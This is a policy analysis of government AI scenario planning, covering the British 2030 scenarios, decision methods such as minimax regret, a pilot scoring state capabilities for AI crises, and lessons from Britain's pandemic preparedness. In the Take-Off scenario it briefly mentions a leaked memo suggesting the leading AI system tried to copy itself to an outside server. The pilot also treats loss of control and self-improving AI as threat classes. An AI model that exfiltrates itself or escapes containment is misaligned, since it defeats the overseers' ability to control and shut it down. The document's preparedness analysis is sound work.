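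Only Take-Off clearly belongs in the short band, and its advanced AI arrives in 2029, the band's last year. In none of the scenarios does advanced AI arrive in 2027 or 2028, although those years are a serious possibility under the AI Futures Project's November forecast. Departments could fill this gap by moving the events of Take-Off two years earlier. The testing law would then look even weaker, because a law that took as long as California's would not take effect until the end of 2027.

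*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on RAND exercises about how the US government should respond once someone has developed AGI. Participants' recommendations depended on how much time they thought was left, which depended on how they defined AGI. Those who expected the first developer to gain an advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have to bypass the government's usual procedures.

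The British set also has little coverage of slow progress. Slow Burn and Open Frontier both assume that progress continues until 2028, so neither describes what would happen if it stalled now.

### What other institutes vary

*Advanced AI Possible Futures*, by the European think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), covers a wider range of speeds of AI progress. Its five scenarios run from a new "AI winter", in which progress and investment dry up, to an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself. They describe the effects on growth, geopolitics, security, the social contract and people's control over their own lives. CFG recommends that governments test their policies against all five scenarios and strengthen any weak areas.

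CFG also warns that rules take years to put in place, while all its scenarios involve rapid change however capable AI becomes. This is surprising, because one of those scenarios is an AI winter. The claim could still be right if businesses and governments have barely begun to use the AI they already have, and the British office also expects further gains from existing systems even if progress slows. But a government that accepted the claim too readily would lose much of the benefit of having a slow scenario.

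In Canada, the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a think tank, ran a one-day exercise in spring 2025 with the Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet. CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios* explores how AI might develop and affect national and global security. It recommends that governments act immediately on the most challenging scenarios because these are becoming more plausible, could arrive soon and would do great harm.

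A single day of discussion is a weak basis for that recommendation, and CIGI calls the findings preliminary. Still, unlike the British set, the Canadian exercise gives ministers a view on where to start, based on a rough judgement of the scenarios' likelihood.

RAND's scenarios are about power between countries. *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*, by Pavel, Ke and colleagues, describes eight outcomes that differ in how centralised AGI development is. A 2025 newsletter, RAND's *How AI Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*, defines AGI as AI that can perform any intellectual task a person can, and says development is decentralised in one of the outcomes, "Cold War 2". The researchers urge policymakers to prepare now.

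These outcomes would help a foreign ministry decide which alliances it might need. They are less useful for deciding whether a five-year programme would finish in time, because they cover what follows if AGI emerges. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from CNAS, another American think tank, likewise avoids judging whether or when AGI will arrive and concentrates on competition between the United States and China. A government could take its dates from one set of scenarios and its balance of power from another. In Take-Off, for example, officials could ask how Britain's position would change if several countries, rather than one, had the leading system.

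### What the British set leaves out

The Government Office for Science gives no probabilities and simply calls them "outside the scope". It does not explain this directly, but it argues for scenarios in general because more data and calculation cannot remove deep uncertainty. That is a fair reason to avoid precise percentages. A 20 per cent figure for Take-Off would look more reliable than it was, and departments might ignore any scenario with a low number.

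The document still contains judgements about likelihood, even without numbers. The office expects frontier development to stay highly concentrated until 2030, which counts against Open Frontier, where many companies and countries compete. It also describes the middle trajectory as the continuation of current trends, which readers could easily take to mean the most likely one. The health department went further when it set aside the two slow scenarios. Rough statements of likelihood, such as which scenarios would surprise the office, would at least let departments compare their assumptions.

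The scenarios also leave out any new action by the British government. The Government Office for Science explains that this lets officials test many policies against the same background. If a scenario already included a new AI regulator, officials couldn't use it to test whether Britain needed one. The office accepts that it is implausible for the government to do nothing before 2030. Assuming inaction makes the scenarios bleaker, which is useful for testing policies but would mislead a minister who read them as forecasts.

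The separation is also incomplete. In Augmented Growth, allies including Britain and the other Five Eyes countries have agreed safety standards for the most capable AI. Officials could not properly use this scenario to test a British campaign for such standards, because in it that campaign, or something like it, has already succeeded.

The single end date is a bigger problem for long investments. The office focuses on outcomes in 2030 so that the scenarios will not go out of date with each new model. When it began in 2023, 2030 was seven years away. A secure test site started in December 2026 might not open until 2030, and training new specialists could take until 2032, so the scenarios end too early to show whether either was worth the money. The outlooks to 2040 help a little, but they are only a few paragraphs each and have no scores. Testing the same plan at 2028, 2030 and 2035 would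 better show when each part becomes useful.

The scenarios contain even less about what a government must be able to do. In Take-Off, a leaked memo suggests that the leading AI system tried to copy itself to an outside server. The narrative doesn't identify which British officials would investigate, how they would get technical evidence from an American partnership, or whether they could disconnect the system from services in Britain. The office encourages departments to ask what capabilities would make them more resilient, but leaves them to work these out from the scenarios. Two ministries could run the same stress test and list different capabilities, and each could assume that the other would be able to switch the system off.

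## How are scenarios turned into investment decisions?

Scenarios help a ministry find weaknesses in its plans, but officials still need a way to divide a budget among proposals that each work in some futures and fail in others. Researchers in other fields have long worked on this problem, and three of their methods are useful here: robust decision making, from long-term policy research; dynamic adaptive policy pathways, from Dutch water management; and capability-based planning, from American defence.

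### Robust decision making

In predict-then-act planning, analysts recommend the policy with the best expected result. *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003) argues that this approach fails under deep uncertainty, which it defines to include disagreement about which outcomes are desirable. If officials can't agree on the assumptions, the analysis may stall. If they do agree, they may choose a policy that suits the expected future and fails in a surprising one.

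Lempert and colleagues look instead for a robust policy, meaning one that performs reasonably well compared with the alternatives across a wide range of futures and under the different values that people hold. They find it by repeated testing:

1. Analysts list the actions available to the government, the uncertainties outside its control, the measures by which people would judge the outcome, and the relationships that connect all of these.
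2. A computer model uses the list to generate hundreds to millions of scenarios, each of which combines a possible state of the world with a policy.
3. The analysts study the results and propose a policy that looks robust.
4. The computer searches for plausible futures in which that policy performs badly.
5. The analysts revise the policy to deal with these failures and search again.
6. Once they have a policy that holds up, they describe the futures in which it would still fail, so that ministers know what they are betting on.

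The researchers demonstrated the method on global sustainable development in the twenty-first century. No policy fixed in advance proved robust. The best policy they found sets environmental targets ten years ahead and adjusts every year to meet them, within limits on cost. It did well under four ways of ranking futures. RAND experts, standing in for people with a range of views, then invented surprises that broke with current trends, and the team tested the policy against those too. The demonstration lacked the detail and public involvement that a real policy would need.

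Probabilities are still useful late in the process, when only a few uncertainties matter. Analysts can then ask how far the probabilities would have to shift before a different policy looked better. A minister may find that question easier to answer than what the probabilities are.

The list of relationships is the hardest part to apply to AI. The sustainability study had a working model of how population, output and the environment affect one another. A ministry has no established model of how, for example, hiring fifty more testers would change the number of dangerous abilities a government finds in time. It could search by hand, by asking a team to imagine a future in which a proposal fails. But Lempert and colleagues cite research showing that people's mental simulations usually involve no more than three key variables and six steps. An AI incident with a late warning, a foreign developer,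 an unsettled law and missing staff already involves four variables.

### Dynamic adaptive policy pathways

Governments change their policies as events unfold, usually without having planned how. *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues, 2013) proposes working out in advance which actions could follow which. Its central idea is that every action has a "sell-by date", after which it no longer meets the plan's objectives. The date differs between scenarios, and planners need only a rough estimate, such as that a dyke will be adequate for 40 to 60 years.

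Planners begin by defining success, then compare that definition with the present and with several possible futures to find gaps. They list actions that could close the gaps and estimate each action's sell-by date, when it would stop working. They join the actions into pathways, so that a new action starts when the previous one reaches that date. They draw the pathways like a metro map, with a line for each action and an interchange wherever the government could switch. They then choose two to four preferred pathways that reflect different points of view, and add signposts and triggers for changing course. The plan separates what the government should do now, what it must prepare now to keep later options open, and what can wait.

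Haasnoot and colleagues tested the method on the IJsselmeer, a large lake that supplies much of the Netherlands with fresh water. They defined success as a century with no floods, no harm to nature, and water shortages at most once every ten years. In their scenarios, the sea rose by 35 to 85 centimetres by 2100, and the population either fell from 16 million to 12 million or grew to 24 million. They estimated that the existing policy would be adequate for about 30 years and that improving the current system would add about ten more.

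The Dutch government still couldn't ignore the matter for 40 years, because some choices rule out others. As the sea rises, the government could let the lake rise with it, which would also store more water for droughts. Or it could keep the lake at its present level and install much bigger pumps, but then it could no longer store extra water by raising the lake.

The trigger for the next action must come before the current policy's sell-by date, by at least the time the next action takes to prepare. If the lake policy lasts 30 years and its replacement takes 12 years to plan and build (an invented figure), the government must decide by year 18. In AI policy, the same calculation can give a date that has already passed. For example, the UK AI Security Institute tests models with the companies' consent. If that arrangement stopped working in two years and a law to replace it took three, Parliament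 would have needed to start a year ago.

The Dutch case is weak evidence that the method works. It was a simplified illustration that relied on expert judgement and preliminary modelling, and it assumed that the climate and society would change at a steady rate. Sell-by dates for AI policies would be much less certain, given that a single assessment by METR moved some forecasts in November 2026. Haasnoot and colleagues also acknowledge that nobody can prove in the short term that a planning method works, or even in the long term without a rival plan for comparison.

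### Capability-based planning

Davis's 2002 study for the US defence department, *Analytic Architecture for Capabilities-Based Planning, Mission-System Analysis, and Transformation*, defines capability-based planning as planning under uncertainty for a wide range of challenges, within a budget that forces choices. Without the budget, planners could produce an endless list of useful things to buy.

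For nearly four decades, American planners had designed their forces around one or two detailed scenarios. This worked reasonably well during the Cold War because the Soviet threat was so large and varied that forces built to oppose it could do many other things. In the 1990s the planners replaced the Soviet scenario with simultaneous wars against Iraq and North Korea, and Davis complains that they came to treat these illustrations as the actual future. He accepts planning against threats but objects to relying on so few. The National Academies' *Naval Analytical Capabilities* (2005) makes the same distinction.

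Under Davis's method, planners first name a broad range of plausible conflicts. His own list has 15, from a North Korean invasion to an attack on drug lords. They then reduce the list to a few demanding tasks that recur across the conflicts, and test ways of carrying out each task in thousands of circumstances. For example, Davis examines what it would take to stop an invading army from the air within 100 kilometres. Success depends on the army's speed and size, the delay while its air defences are still working, the number of aircraft and missiles available, and how many vehicles each can destroy in a day. In one combination that works, the defenders have the equivalent of at least 100 fighter aircraft, each able to destroy four armoured vehicles a day, and the army advances slowly, loses its air defences within a day and stops after losing 1,000 vehicles. The planner learns when an option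 works, which is more useful than a single score, and which components are critical, meaning that the whole operation fails if one of them does.

Planners consider cost last. In an example from Davis with invented numbers, they score each option from 0 to 10 against four goals, weight the goals, and divide the weighted score by the cost. The existing force scores 5 on every goal. The last column below shows the results recalculated to count only the improvement over that score.

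| Option | Effectiveness | Cost ($bn) | Effectiveness per $bn | Improvement per $bn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small bombs | 6.2 | 0.05 | 123 | 23 |
| Standing joint headquarters | 6.8 | 0.25 | 27 | 7.0 |
| Support for independent brigades | 7.1 | 0.30 | 24 | 6.9 |
| Extra fighter squadron | 6.2 | 0.60 | 10 | 1.9 |
| Smaller command and surveillance package | 6.4 | 1.00 | 6 | 1.4 |
| Larger command and surveillance package | 7.0 | 2.00 | 4 | 1.0 |

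Davis's ratio gives each option credit for the 5 points that the government would have anyway. Correcting this doesn't change the order here, although the headquarters and the brigades become almost equal. The same error could seriously distort other decisions. An option that cost $10 million and achieved nothing would still score 5, giving it a ratio of 500 and putting it at the top of the table. A ministry that used the formula for AI might fund many cheap guidance documents even if they achieved little.

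Davis also argues that probabilities can't determine how much of a capability is enough. A war may be unlikely because the United States is ready to fight it, so cutting forces on the grounds that war is unlikely could make it more likely. The argument also applies to attackers who use AI, since a well-defended country is a less attractive target. It applies less clearly to accidents, because an emergency plan doesn't prevent engineers from making mistakes.

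He leaves the final balance to political judgement and says there is no rigorous way to trade one kind of capability against another. He does suggest making separate scorecards for the near, middle and long term, as the following example does.

### A worked example

Suppose a government is choosing between an emergency plan, an evaluation institute and a training programme, each of which would use its whole budget. The plan would be ready soon but would slowly go out of date. The institute would be useful within a year and would improve with experience. The training programme would produce specialists only after several years. The table shows the benefit of each investment in points, using invented values. The figure in brackets is the regret, which is how many points the investment falls short of the best choice on the same timeline.

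| Investment | Short timeline | Medium timeline | Long timeline | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency plan | 8 (0) | 5 (3) | 3 (6) | 6 |
| Evaluation institute | 6 (2) | 8 (0) | 6 (3) | 3 |
| Training programme | 1 (7) | 6 (2) | 9 (0) | 7 |

If the government chose the training programme and the timeline turned out to be short, it would get 1 point when it could have had 8, a regret of 7. The "minimax regret" rule is to choose the investment whose largest regret is smallest. Here that is the institute, which is never more than 3 points behind the best choice. The government can use this rule without assigning probabilities to the timelines.

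If the government has a probability for each timeline, it can multiply an investment's benefit under each timeline by that probability and add up the results, though the total will depend on whose forecasts it uses.

| Chance of short, medium, long | Emergency plan | Evaluation institute | Training programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 | **6.9** | 6.4 | 2.8 |
| 0.1, 0.2, 0.7 | 3.9 | 6.4 | **7.6** |

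The institute scores 6.4 and ranks second under both sets of probabilities, so a government that chose it would lose little whichever set was right.

The test that Lempert and colleagues recommend shows how the best choice depends on the probabilities. The emergency plan scores 2 points more than the institute on a short timeline and 3 points fewer on a medium or long one, so it is the better of the two only if the chance of a short timeline is above 60 per cent. The training programme beats the institute only if the chance of a long timeline is above a threshold, which lies between 40 and 62.5 per cent depending on how the remaining probability is divided between short and medium timelines. If neither the short nor the long timeline is more than 40 per cent likely, the institute is best.

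Some real forecasts fall outside that range. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, using its strict definition of AGI, puts the chance of a long timeline above 80 per cent and would fund training. A minister who accepted the AI Futures Project's November forecast might well put the chance of a short timeline above 60 per cent and fund the emergency plan. Two ministers with these views could still agree to fund the institute as a compromise, which is a practical advantage of looking for robust choices.

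The government might do better by splitting the budget. If each investment's benefit is proportional to the money spent on it, putting seven eighths into the institute and one eighth into training gives 5.4 points on a short timeline, 7.8 on a medium one and 6.4 on a long one. The largest regret falls from 3 to about 2.6, the lowest of any split.

The best split gives the emergency plan nothing because the calculation assumes that benefits rise in proportion to spending, which is unrealistic for all three investments. The first few pages of an emergency plan, which list who is in charge and how to reach them, are probably worth more than the next hundred. An eighth of a training budget may be too little to run even one course. With more realistic assumptions, the government would probably spend a small amount on the emergency plan and might spend nothing on training until it could pay for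 a whole programme.

The example makes other assumptions that a ministry should check. It treats benefits to security, health and the economy as measurable on one scale. It also treats the investments as independent, although an institute needs trained people and an emergency plan works better if someone can analyse the model involved. Finally, it assumes that the government chooses once and never revises its decision. Under the Dutch approach, the government could fund the institute now and decide about training in two years, but any specialists it trained would then be ready two years later.

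Minimax regret also has a weakness, because the result can depend on proposals that nobody would choose. Suppose an official suggests a crash programme worth 13 points on a short timeline, 2 on a medium one and 1 on a long one. Its largest regret is 8, so the government rejects it. But the best result on a short timeline is now 13 points, which raises the institute's largest regret from 3 to 7. The emergency plan's largest regret is still 6, so the government should now choose that plan, although neither it nor the institute has changed. Someone could therefore manipulate the result by adding an extravagant proposal to the list. Officials should remove unrealistic options before they calculate regret, and check whether the answer changes when they remove any of the others.

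### A pilot for AI crises

The most direct attempt to apply these ideas to AI is the pilot that Mengesha and colleagues published in August 2026. They chose four classes of threat that experts consider especially severe. For each class, they picked three features with two possible values each, giving eight combinations.

| Threat class | Features that vary |
|---|---|
| Loss of control | Whether access to the AI is concentrated or widespread; whether the harm is tangible; whether AI has been improving itself |
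| Concentration of power | Whether someone intends the outcome; whether they have the authority to use AI in this way; whether AI acts without human approval |
| Biological threats | Intent; authority; concentration of access |
| Cyber threats | Intent; concentration of access; human approval |

The researchers then looked for published scenarios that fitted each combination. A complete set would have 32 scenarios, but theirs has 28 (29 in one of their charts). When several scenarios fitted the same combination, they favoured the more severe ones.

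The exercise also covers 65 state capabilities, such as containing a deployed model or mobilising institutions. Pairing each one with every scenario gives 1,820 combinations, so the team had time to rate only 13 capabilities, each at most twice. Each rating consists of three yes-or-no questions, which the researchers call gates, and two scores from 1 to 3. The scenario's severity has a separate score.

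| Rating | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Applicable (A) | Whether the scenario creates a need for the capability |
| Deployable (D) | Whether a competent government could improvise it in time |
| Necessary (N) | Whether the response would fail without it |
| Effectiveness (E) | From 1, no noticeable difference, to 3, a change in the course of the crisis |
| Externalities (X) | From 1, only money and effort, to 3, severe or lasting harm to other people |
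| Severity of the scenario (S) | 1 for a national crisis, 2 for a global catastrophe, 3 for a threat to human existence |

Timing can change a rating, so the raters divide each scenario into stages. They find the earliest stage at which the need exists, a well-meaning government would know about it and agree to act, and the action could reach its target. They rate effectiveness and harm at that stage. To decide whether the government could improvise, they allow it more time, up to the point where further delay would make things worse. They also write down their reasons before giving a score, so others can see where they disagree.

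A government can then choose the decision rule that suits its priorities. Each rule is a condition, and a capability's score is the share of scenarios in which the capability meets that condition.

| Rule | Condition | What the government wants |
|---|---|---|
| No-regret | A = yes, E ≥ 2, X ≤ 2 | Help without severe side effects |
| Decisive-only | E = 3, X ≤ 2 | A change in the course of the crisis |
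| Do-no-harm | E ≥ 2, X = 1 | Help that costs only money and effort |
| Load-bearing | N = yes, E ≥ 2 | Help that has no substitute |
| Worst-case | N = yes, E ≥ 2, S = 3 | The same, but only in threats to human existence |

Suppose the capability is the power to order a cloud company to withdraw a model that a criminal group is using to attack power grids around the world. The raters might decide that the order is applicable and necessary, that it would stop the attack (E = 3), and that it would do significant harm to businesses that rely on the model (X = 2). The scenario is a global catastrophe (S = 2). The capability then meets the no-regret, decisive-only and load-bearing conditions, but not the other two. However, the paper states the worst-case rule inconsistently, and another footnote gives the condition as S ≥ 2, under which the order would qualify.

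The names of the rules can be misleading, since a capability in the pilot can top the no-regret column without being useful in every scenario. The conditions also don't account for how much a capability costs to build, so a secure test site could score the same as a telephone list. A government would need something like Davis's scorecard before it could set a budget.

### What the pilot found

Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked first or nearly first under most of the rules. Mengesha and colleagues conclude that if this pattern holds with more raters, a government could start on coordination before deciding how much risk to accept. They suggest naming a lead institution for each class of crisis and checking which companies and allied regulators would take part in a response.

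The exception is the decisive-only rule, under which mobilising institutions scores 0.04 (one scenario in 28). Containing a deployed model scores highest, at 0.32 (nine in 28). This is plausible, since coordination helps in almost any crisis but does not by itself stop the model.

The other four rules agree partly because they all count a capability as useful if its effectiveness is 2 or more, so they give credit for many of the same ratings. The decisive-only rule requires a 3 and gives a very different answer. A government therefore has to decide early whether it wants measures that help a little in many crises or measures that end a few.

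The raters judged that 12 of the 13 capabilities would need preparation, but the need varies by type of crisis. The researchers measured the gap between the capabilities that scenarios call for and those a government could improvise. It was 62 per cent for loss of control and 57 per cent for concentration of power, compared with 38 per cent for biological threats and 36 per cent for cyber threats. Governments already have health agencies and cyber security centres that could take on part of the work.

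Some loss-of-control scenarios need 12 of the 13 capabilities at once, and the response fails if any of the 12 is missing. The decision rules rank capabilities one at a time, so a government that funded the top six might still be unable to end the crisis. For consistency, the raters also assume that any capability needed later in the response is already in place. That is a sensible way to judge each capability on its merits, but it means an effectiveness score can depend on capabilities the government doesn't have. In these scenarios, a ministry should compare complete packages, as Davis does with his critical components.

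In the pilot, nine of the 13 capabilities are useful in scenarios that don't threaten human existence. Only the worst cases require the other four, which are for containing computing power, models, deployed systems and infrastructure. If the full assessment produced similar results, preparing for the worst cases would add only a few capabilities to those governments needed anyway.

The researchers call all these numbers illustrative. They also tried using language models as raters, which could make a full assessment affordable, but say the models' ratings would first need to be checked against those of human experts.

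### Does leaving out probabilities avoid prediction?

Mengesha and colleagues give every scenario the same weight and present this as a way to plan without relying on forecasts. They concede that the choice of which scenarios to include then acts as the weighting, and the worked example shows that this effect can be strong.

Suppose a team writes one scenario for each timeline and averages the benefits. The institute scores 6.7, and the emergency plan and the training programme score 5.3 each. If the team finds short timelines more interesting and writes four scenarios about them, but only one each for medium and long, the emergency plan scores 6.7 and the institute 6.3. The team hasn't stated any probabilities, but the result is the same as if it had judged a short timeline two thirds likely.

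Minimax regret is safer in this respect, since three more copies of a scenario don't change the largest regret. But the result still depends on which scenarios the team includes. If the team left out the short timeline, in effect treating it as impossible, the training programme's largest regret would drop from 7 to 2 and the programme would replace the institute as the best choice.

The pilot's own scenarios have a similar bias. The researchers compared them with the five futures in Britain's *AI Scenarios 2030* and found that each scenario could happen in at least two of those futures. On that basis, they describe the resulting capabilities as no-regret under the government's own uncertainty. But a scenario can meet that test without fitting all five futures, and compatibility with Slow Burn, the future with the slowest progress, was only 14 per cent. The researchers acknowledge that most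 of their scenarios fit Take-Off better, and the rule of favouring the more severe scenario adds to this bias. A capability could therefore score well in the pilot but rarely be needed on a long timeline.

Scoring capabilities by the share of scenarios in which they help also treats every scenario as equally important. A capability that helps in 25 of 28 scenarios gets a high score even if the other three matter most. Robust decision making addresses this problem directly because its analysts look for the scenarios in which an option fails. A government using the pilot's matrix could do the same by listing the scenarios in which each high-scoring capability is useless or harmful.

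So the method still relies on predictions, but it makes them easier to see and change. Once the ratings exist, recalculating with new weights is quick. A ministry could publish the number of scenarios in each timeline band, then repeat the calculation with the weights of a forecaster who expects advanced AI by 2028 and one who expects it after 2050. Capabilities that rank highly under both sets of weights are good candidates for early funding. Where the rankings differ, ministers would have to decide which forecaster they trust more, or fund some of the top capabilities from each ranking.

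The matrix would still show only what a government needs, not what it already has. Mengesha and colleagues also deliberately left out triggers, so it can't show when to start building a capability that could wait. To work that out, a ministry would have to estimate how long each capability would take to build and when whatever it relies on now will stop being adequate.

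## How well has national scenario planning worked for other threats?

Governments have long used imagined scenarios to prepare for pandemics, terrorist attacks, floods and bank failures, and real emergencies have since tested some of their plans. The record of Britain's pandemic planning is unusually full because a public inquiry with legal powers to demand documents has examined it.

### Britain prepared for influenza

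Hallett (2024), who chairs the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, concluded in its *Module 1 report* that Britain had been ill prepared for any catastrophic emergency. Hallett recalls that in 2019 many people in Britain and abroad believed the country was among the best prepared in the world for a pandemic.

The national risk assessments contained two worst-case scenarios for infectious disease, one for an influenza pandemic and one for an outbreak of some other new disease. The table shows how many deaths officials assumed in each.

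| Year of assessment | Influenza pandemic | Other new disease |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 750,000 | 200 |
| 2016 | 750,000 | 101 to 1,000 |
| 2019 | 820,000 | 200 |

By June 2023, more than 225,000 people in Britain had died with Covid-19. Officials had therefore imagined a disaster larger than the one that came, but only from influenza. They had modelled the second scenario on SARS, a coronavirus that infected about 8,000 people worldwide in 2002 and 2003, and its death toll was too low by a factor of more than a thousand. (The influenza figures assume no countermeasures, whereas the Covid-19 figure follows lockdowns and vaccines, so the two aren't strictly comparable.)

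Officials assumed that a plan for influenza would work for any pandemic. They also assumed that influenza would spread whatever the government did, so they planned to care for the sick and bury the dead rather than to stop people catching it. Only the small scenario relied on tracing patients' contacts. As a result, Britain had no system for testing and tracing that it could expand, and nobody had studied what a lockdown would do to the rest of the country. Economic output fell by a quarter between February and April 2020, partly because of the lockdown.

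Katharine Hammond, who ran the government's emergency planning secretariat from 2016 to 2020, told the inquiry that planning for several kinds of pandemic would have taken more staff than she had. Two former chief scientific advisers wanted a range of scenarios anyway, and Hallett agreed with them. She also rejected the claim that nobody could have foreseen Covid-19, since SARS and MERS had already shown that coronaviruses could be dangerous. One more scenario would have cost very little compared with the pandemic, but it might not have changed what the government built, because officials didn't always act on the scenarios they had.

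The UK's risk assessments from 2008 to 2019 repeatedly stated that the health department had a national plan for SARS. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry asked for this plan but never received it, and the Inquiry's chair, Baroness Hallett, is not satisfied that it ever existed.

### Exercises without follow-up

British officials rehearsed a coronavirus outbreak in June 2003, in a SARS exercise called Exercise Shipshape. Participants drew attention to contact tracing, quarantine, protective equipment, spare hospital capacity and a strategy for care homes, all of which were problems again during the COVID-19 pandemic in 2020.

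In February 2016, participants in Exercise Alice worked through an imagined outbreak of MERS that grew from three patients to 50 confirmed cases with 650 possible contacts. They discussed how South Korea had quarantined about 17,000 people during its own outbreak the year before. They agreed on 12 actions, including a plan to expand testing, a briefing on South Korea's experience and a comparison of quarantine with voluntary isolation. The health department was supposed to assign these actions to people but did not. Its top official told the inquiry that the department had partly completed some of them. The department never finished the South Korean briefing or the work on quarantine.

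The largest rehearsal was Exercise Cygnus, which lasted three days in October 2016 and involved more than 950 people (Public Health England, *Exercise Cygnus Report*, 2017). It started in the seventh week of an imaginary influenza pandemic that would affect up to half the population and cause between 200,000 and 400,000 extra deaths. That was too late to practise stopping the disease, and a minister later confirmed that the organisers had not designed the exercise for that purpose, or for any disease other than influenza (Parallel Parliament, *Tuesday 20th October 2020*, 2020).

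Participants in Exercise Cygnus found that hospitals, social care and the services that handle deaths could not expand enough. The *Exercise Cygnus Report* also records that local officials doubted whether social care could look after patients moved there to free hospital beds, as was planned. English councils are responsible for much of that care, and eight local emergency partnerships took part in the exercise. But according to Peters in *Lloyd*, a trade magazine article, the inquiry heard that central government kept the lessons secret from local government.

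The UK government's *About Exercise Cygnus* says that the government accepted all 22 recommendations and has "taken forward" actions on every one. Those actions may not have been finished, and Hallett concluded that Britain had not learned enough from its exercises. One recommendation clearly did produce something useful, a draft law for an influenza pandemic. The government quickly adapted the draft into the Coronavirus Act in 2020, because many of the legal powers it needed were the same for both diseases.

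### Countries that had already had an outbreak

South Korea and Taiwan provide the inquiry's best evidence that preparation can work. After MERS, South Korea added spare hospital beds and isolation rooms, and built a network of public and private laboratories that could expand testing quickly. It was detecting Covid-19 cases and isolating carriers in January 2020. Taiwan, which had experienced SARS, also expanded testing within days, quarantined people who might have been exposed and restricted travel early.

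Both places had already suffered a real outbreak, so they aren't a clean test of scenario planning. That experience may have made it easier to find the money and persuade the public to accept quarantine. Britain had only one confirmed case of SARS. Its worst recent outbreak was the 2009 swine flu pandemic, which was mild enough that many of Britain's stockpiles went unused. Hallett believes this gave the government a false sense of security.

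In 2015, Britain responded to the Ebola epidemic of 2013 to 2016 by setting up a programme for rare and dangerous infections. It included four centres for airborne diseases, with two beds each. Hallett considers the programme a notable success for small outbreaks, but eight beds would be of little use in a pandemic.

### American lists, rankings and stress tests

The American planning scenarios of the 2000s covered too narrow a range of threats, with 12 of them concerning terrorism. According to Mengesha and colleagues, this fixed set also continued to shape the country's list of emergency capabilities long after the threats had changed. This is good evidence that the scenarios distorted the list, but not that the distortion harmed the response to any disaster. Evidence of harm would be a disaster in which the country lacked a capability that a broader set of scenarios would have led it to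 build.

Governments can also compare their preparations with those of other countries. The Global Health Security Index scored 195 countries in October 2019 and ranked the United States first and Britain second. Both countries then fared badly in the COVID-19 pandemic, which casts doubt on the scores but doesn't prove they were useless. A fair test would compare many countries and adjust for the age of their populations and how thoroughly they counted deaths. Still, an assessor who relied on official documents would have given Britain credit for a SARS plan that may not have existed.

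The 2009 stress test of American banks is usually considered a success. The Federal Reserve examined how 19 of the largest banks would cope with a deeper recession than forecasters expected, then required ten of them to raise a total of about $75 billion. One clear advantage over Exercise Alice was that each bank received a specific figure and a deadline. But regulators designed the test during the financial crisis, so it is weak evidence about planning in advance. The US Treasury had also promised to provide any capital that the banks couldn't raise privately, so it is hard to tell how much of the recovery in confidence came from the test.

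The other common example is Dutch flood planning, which uses the monitor-and-adapt approach. It shows that a government can plan this way, but it doesn't show that the approach has prevented a flood. Dutch defences are designed to withstand all but extremely rare storms, so several years without a disaster would be likely under almost any competent plan.

### What existed before each crisis

*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a study for the British policy institute Chatham House, examines three crises. Mengesha and colleagues cite it as evidence that governments and companies built their response networks during these crises rather than beforehand, but the study's own account is more mixed.

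In the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008, governments mainly gave more power to central banks, finance ministries and the G20, which already existed. Even the Financial Stability Board, which governments created to monitor the world's financial system, replaced an earlier forum. Chatham House concludes that crises speed up the use of existing institutions but rarely create new ones.

WannaCry, a program that locked people's files and demanded a ransom, fits the claim a little better. In May 2017 it infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day and cost Britain's health service £92 million. Private companies led the initial response and shared information through informal contacts. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre was new but had enough technical credibility to coordinate them. Some hospital trusts shut down their own systems because central advice came too late.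 Luck also contributed to Britain's success, because an independent researcher stopped the spread on the evening of the attack by buying a domain name.

Covid-19 is the clearest case of improvisation. The World Health Organization could not enforce its advice, and countries chose very different policies.

The researchers conclude that the response to the financial crisis succeeded because four conditions held at once: the crisis harmed all the major powers, capable institutions already existed, experts agreed on the cause, and a few bodies had the authority to act. The conditions are plausible, but three cases are too few to show which ones mattered. The researchers also acknowledge that people still dispute whether the financial response succeeded.

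Wilkinson and colleagues use these cases to argue that binding global rules on AI may become possible only after a crisis, so governments should draft agreements now, an approach they call second best. They point to a 2016 agreement to phase down certain gases used in refrigeration, which American officials and their allies had fully drafted years before enough countries would accept it. Like the British influenza bill, this draft saved time when the politics changed. But a crisis may not change the politics. The researchers note that Covid-19 produced few lasting international arrangements and that countries' climate commitments remain too weak.

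### What made the difference

Planning for a wide range of scenarios appears to help, but it isn't enough. Exercise Alice gave British officials a coronavirus scenario four years before Covid-19 and pointed them to South Korea's experience, yet they didn't build the testing system they would need. South Korea prepared for a repeat of one disease and did well because it paid for beds and laboratories.

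The British record suggests that follow-up matters more. An exercise is useful only if someone has the job, the money and a deadline for fixing what it reveals. The influenza bill cost little and was clearly someone's responsibility, and officials completed the draft. Spare hospital capacity is expensive every year and looks wasteful until an emergency, and Britain entered 2020 with its health and care services close to or beyond their limits.

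Regular revision matters too. Britain's only pandemic strategy dated from 2011, and the government virtually abandoned it when it was first tested by a pandemic. Hallett recommends a national pandemic exercise at least every three years, with the findings published within three months and a plan of action within six. The UK government (2025) proposed large national exercises every year from 2026 to 2030, which is more often than the pandemic exercises she asked for. However, it said that publishing the lessons could take up to 12 months.

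Scenario planning may have a better record than these cases suggest, because inquiries study disasters and so mostly find plans that failed. If an exercise leads an official to fix a weak point and the emergency then passes without much harm, nobody holds an inquiry.

### Where the comparison with AI is weak

Hallett's report lists 11 major epidemics and pandemics since 1889. Planners could see from that list that coronaviruses were a threat and roughly how often new diseases appear. In 2019 it was reasonable to say that Britain should plan for a coronavirus, because two had already caused deadly outbreaks. Planners have no comparable record for AI, so they can't make the same argument about a kind of AI failure that has never happened. Hallett wants governments to give likelihood less weight, but they must still decide which scenarios deserve attention.

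Private companies also control much more of what a government would need. As Chatham House points out, they hold most of the information about what AI systems can do, how they behave and how they fail. Scientists around the world could study the Covid-19 virus in their own laboratories, but they couldn't do the same with an unreleased AI model. WannaCry is a closer comparison, since private companies led the response to it. An AI version of Exercise Cygnus would therefore be of limited use unless AI developers and cloud companies took part.

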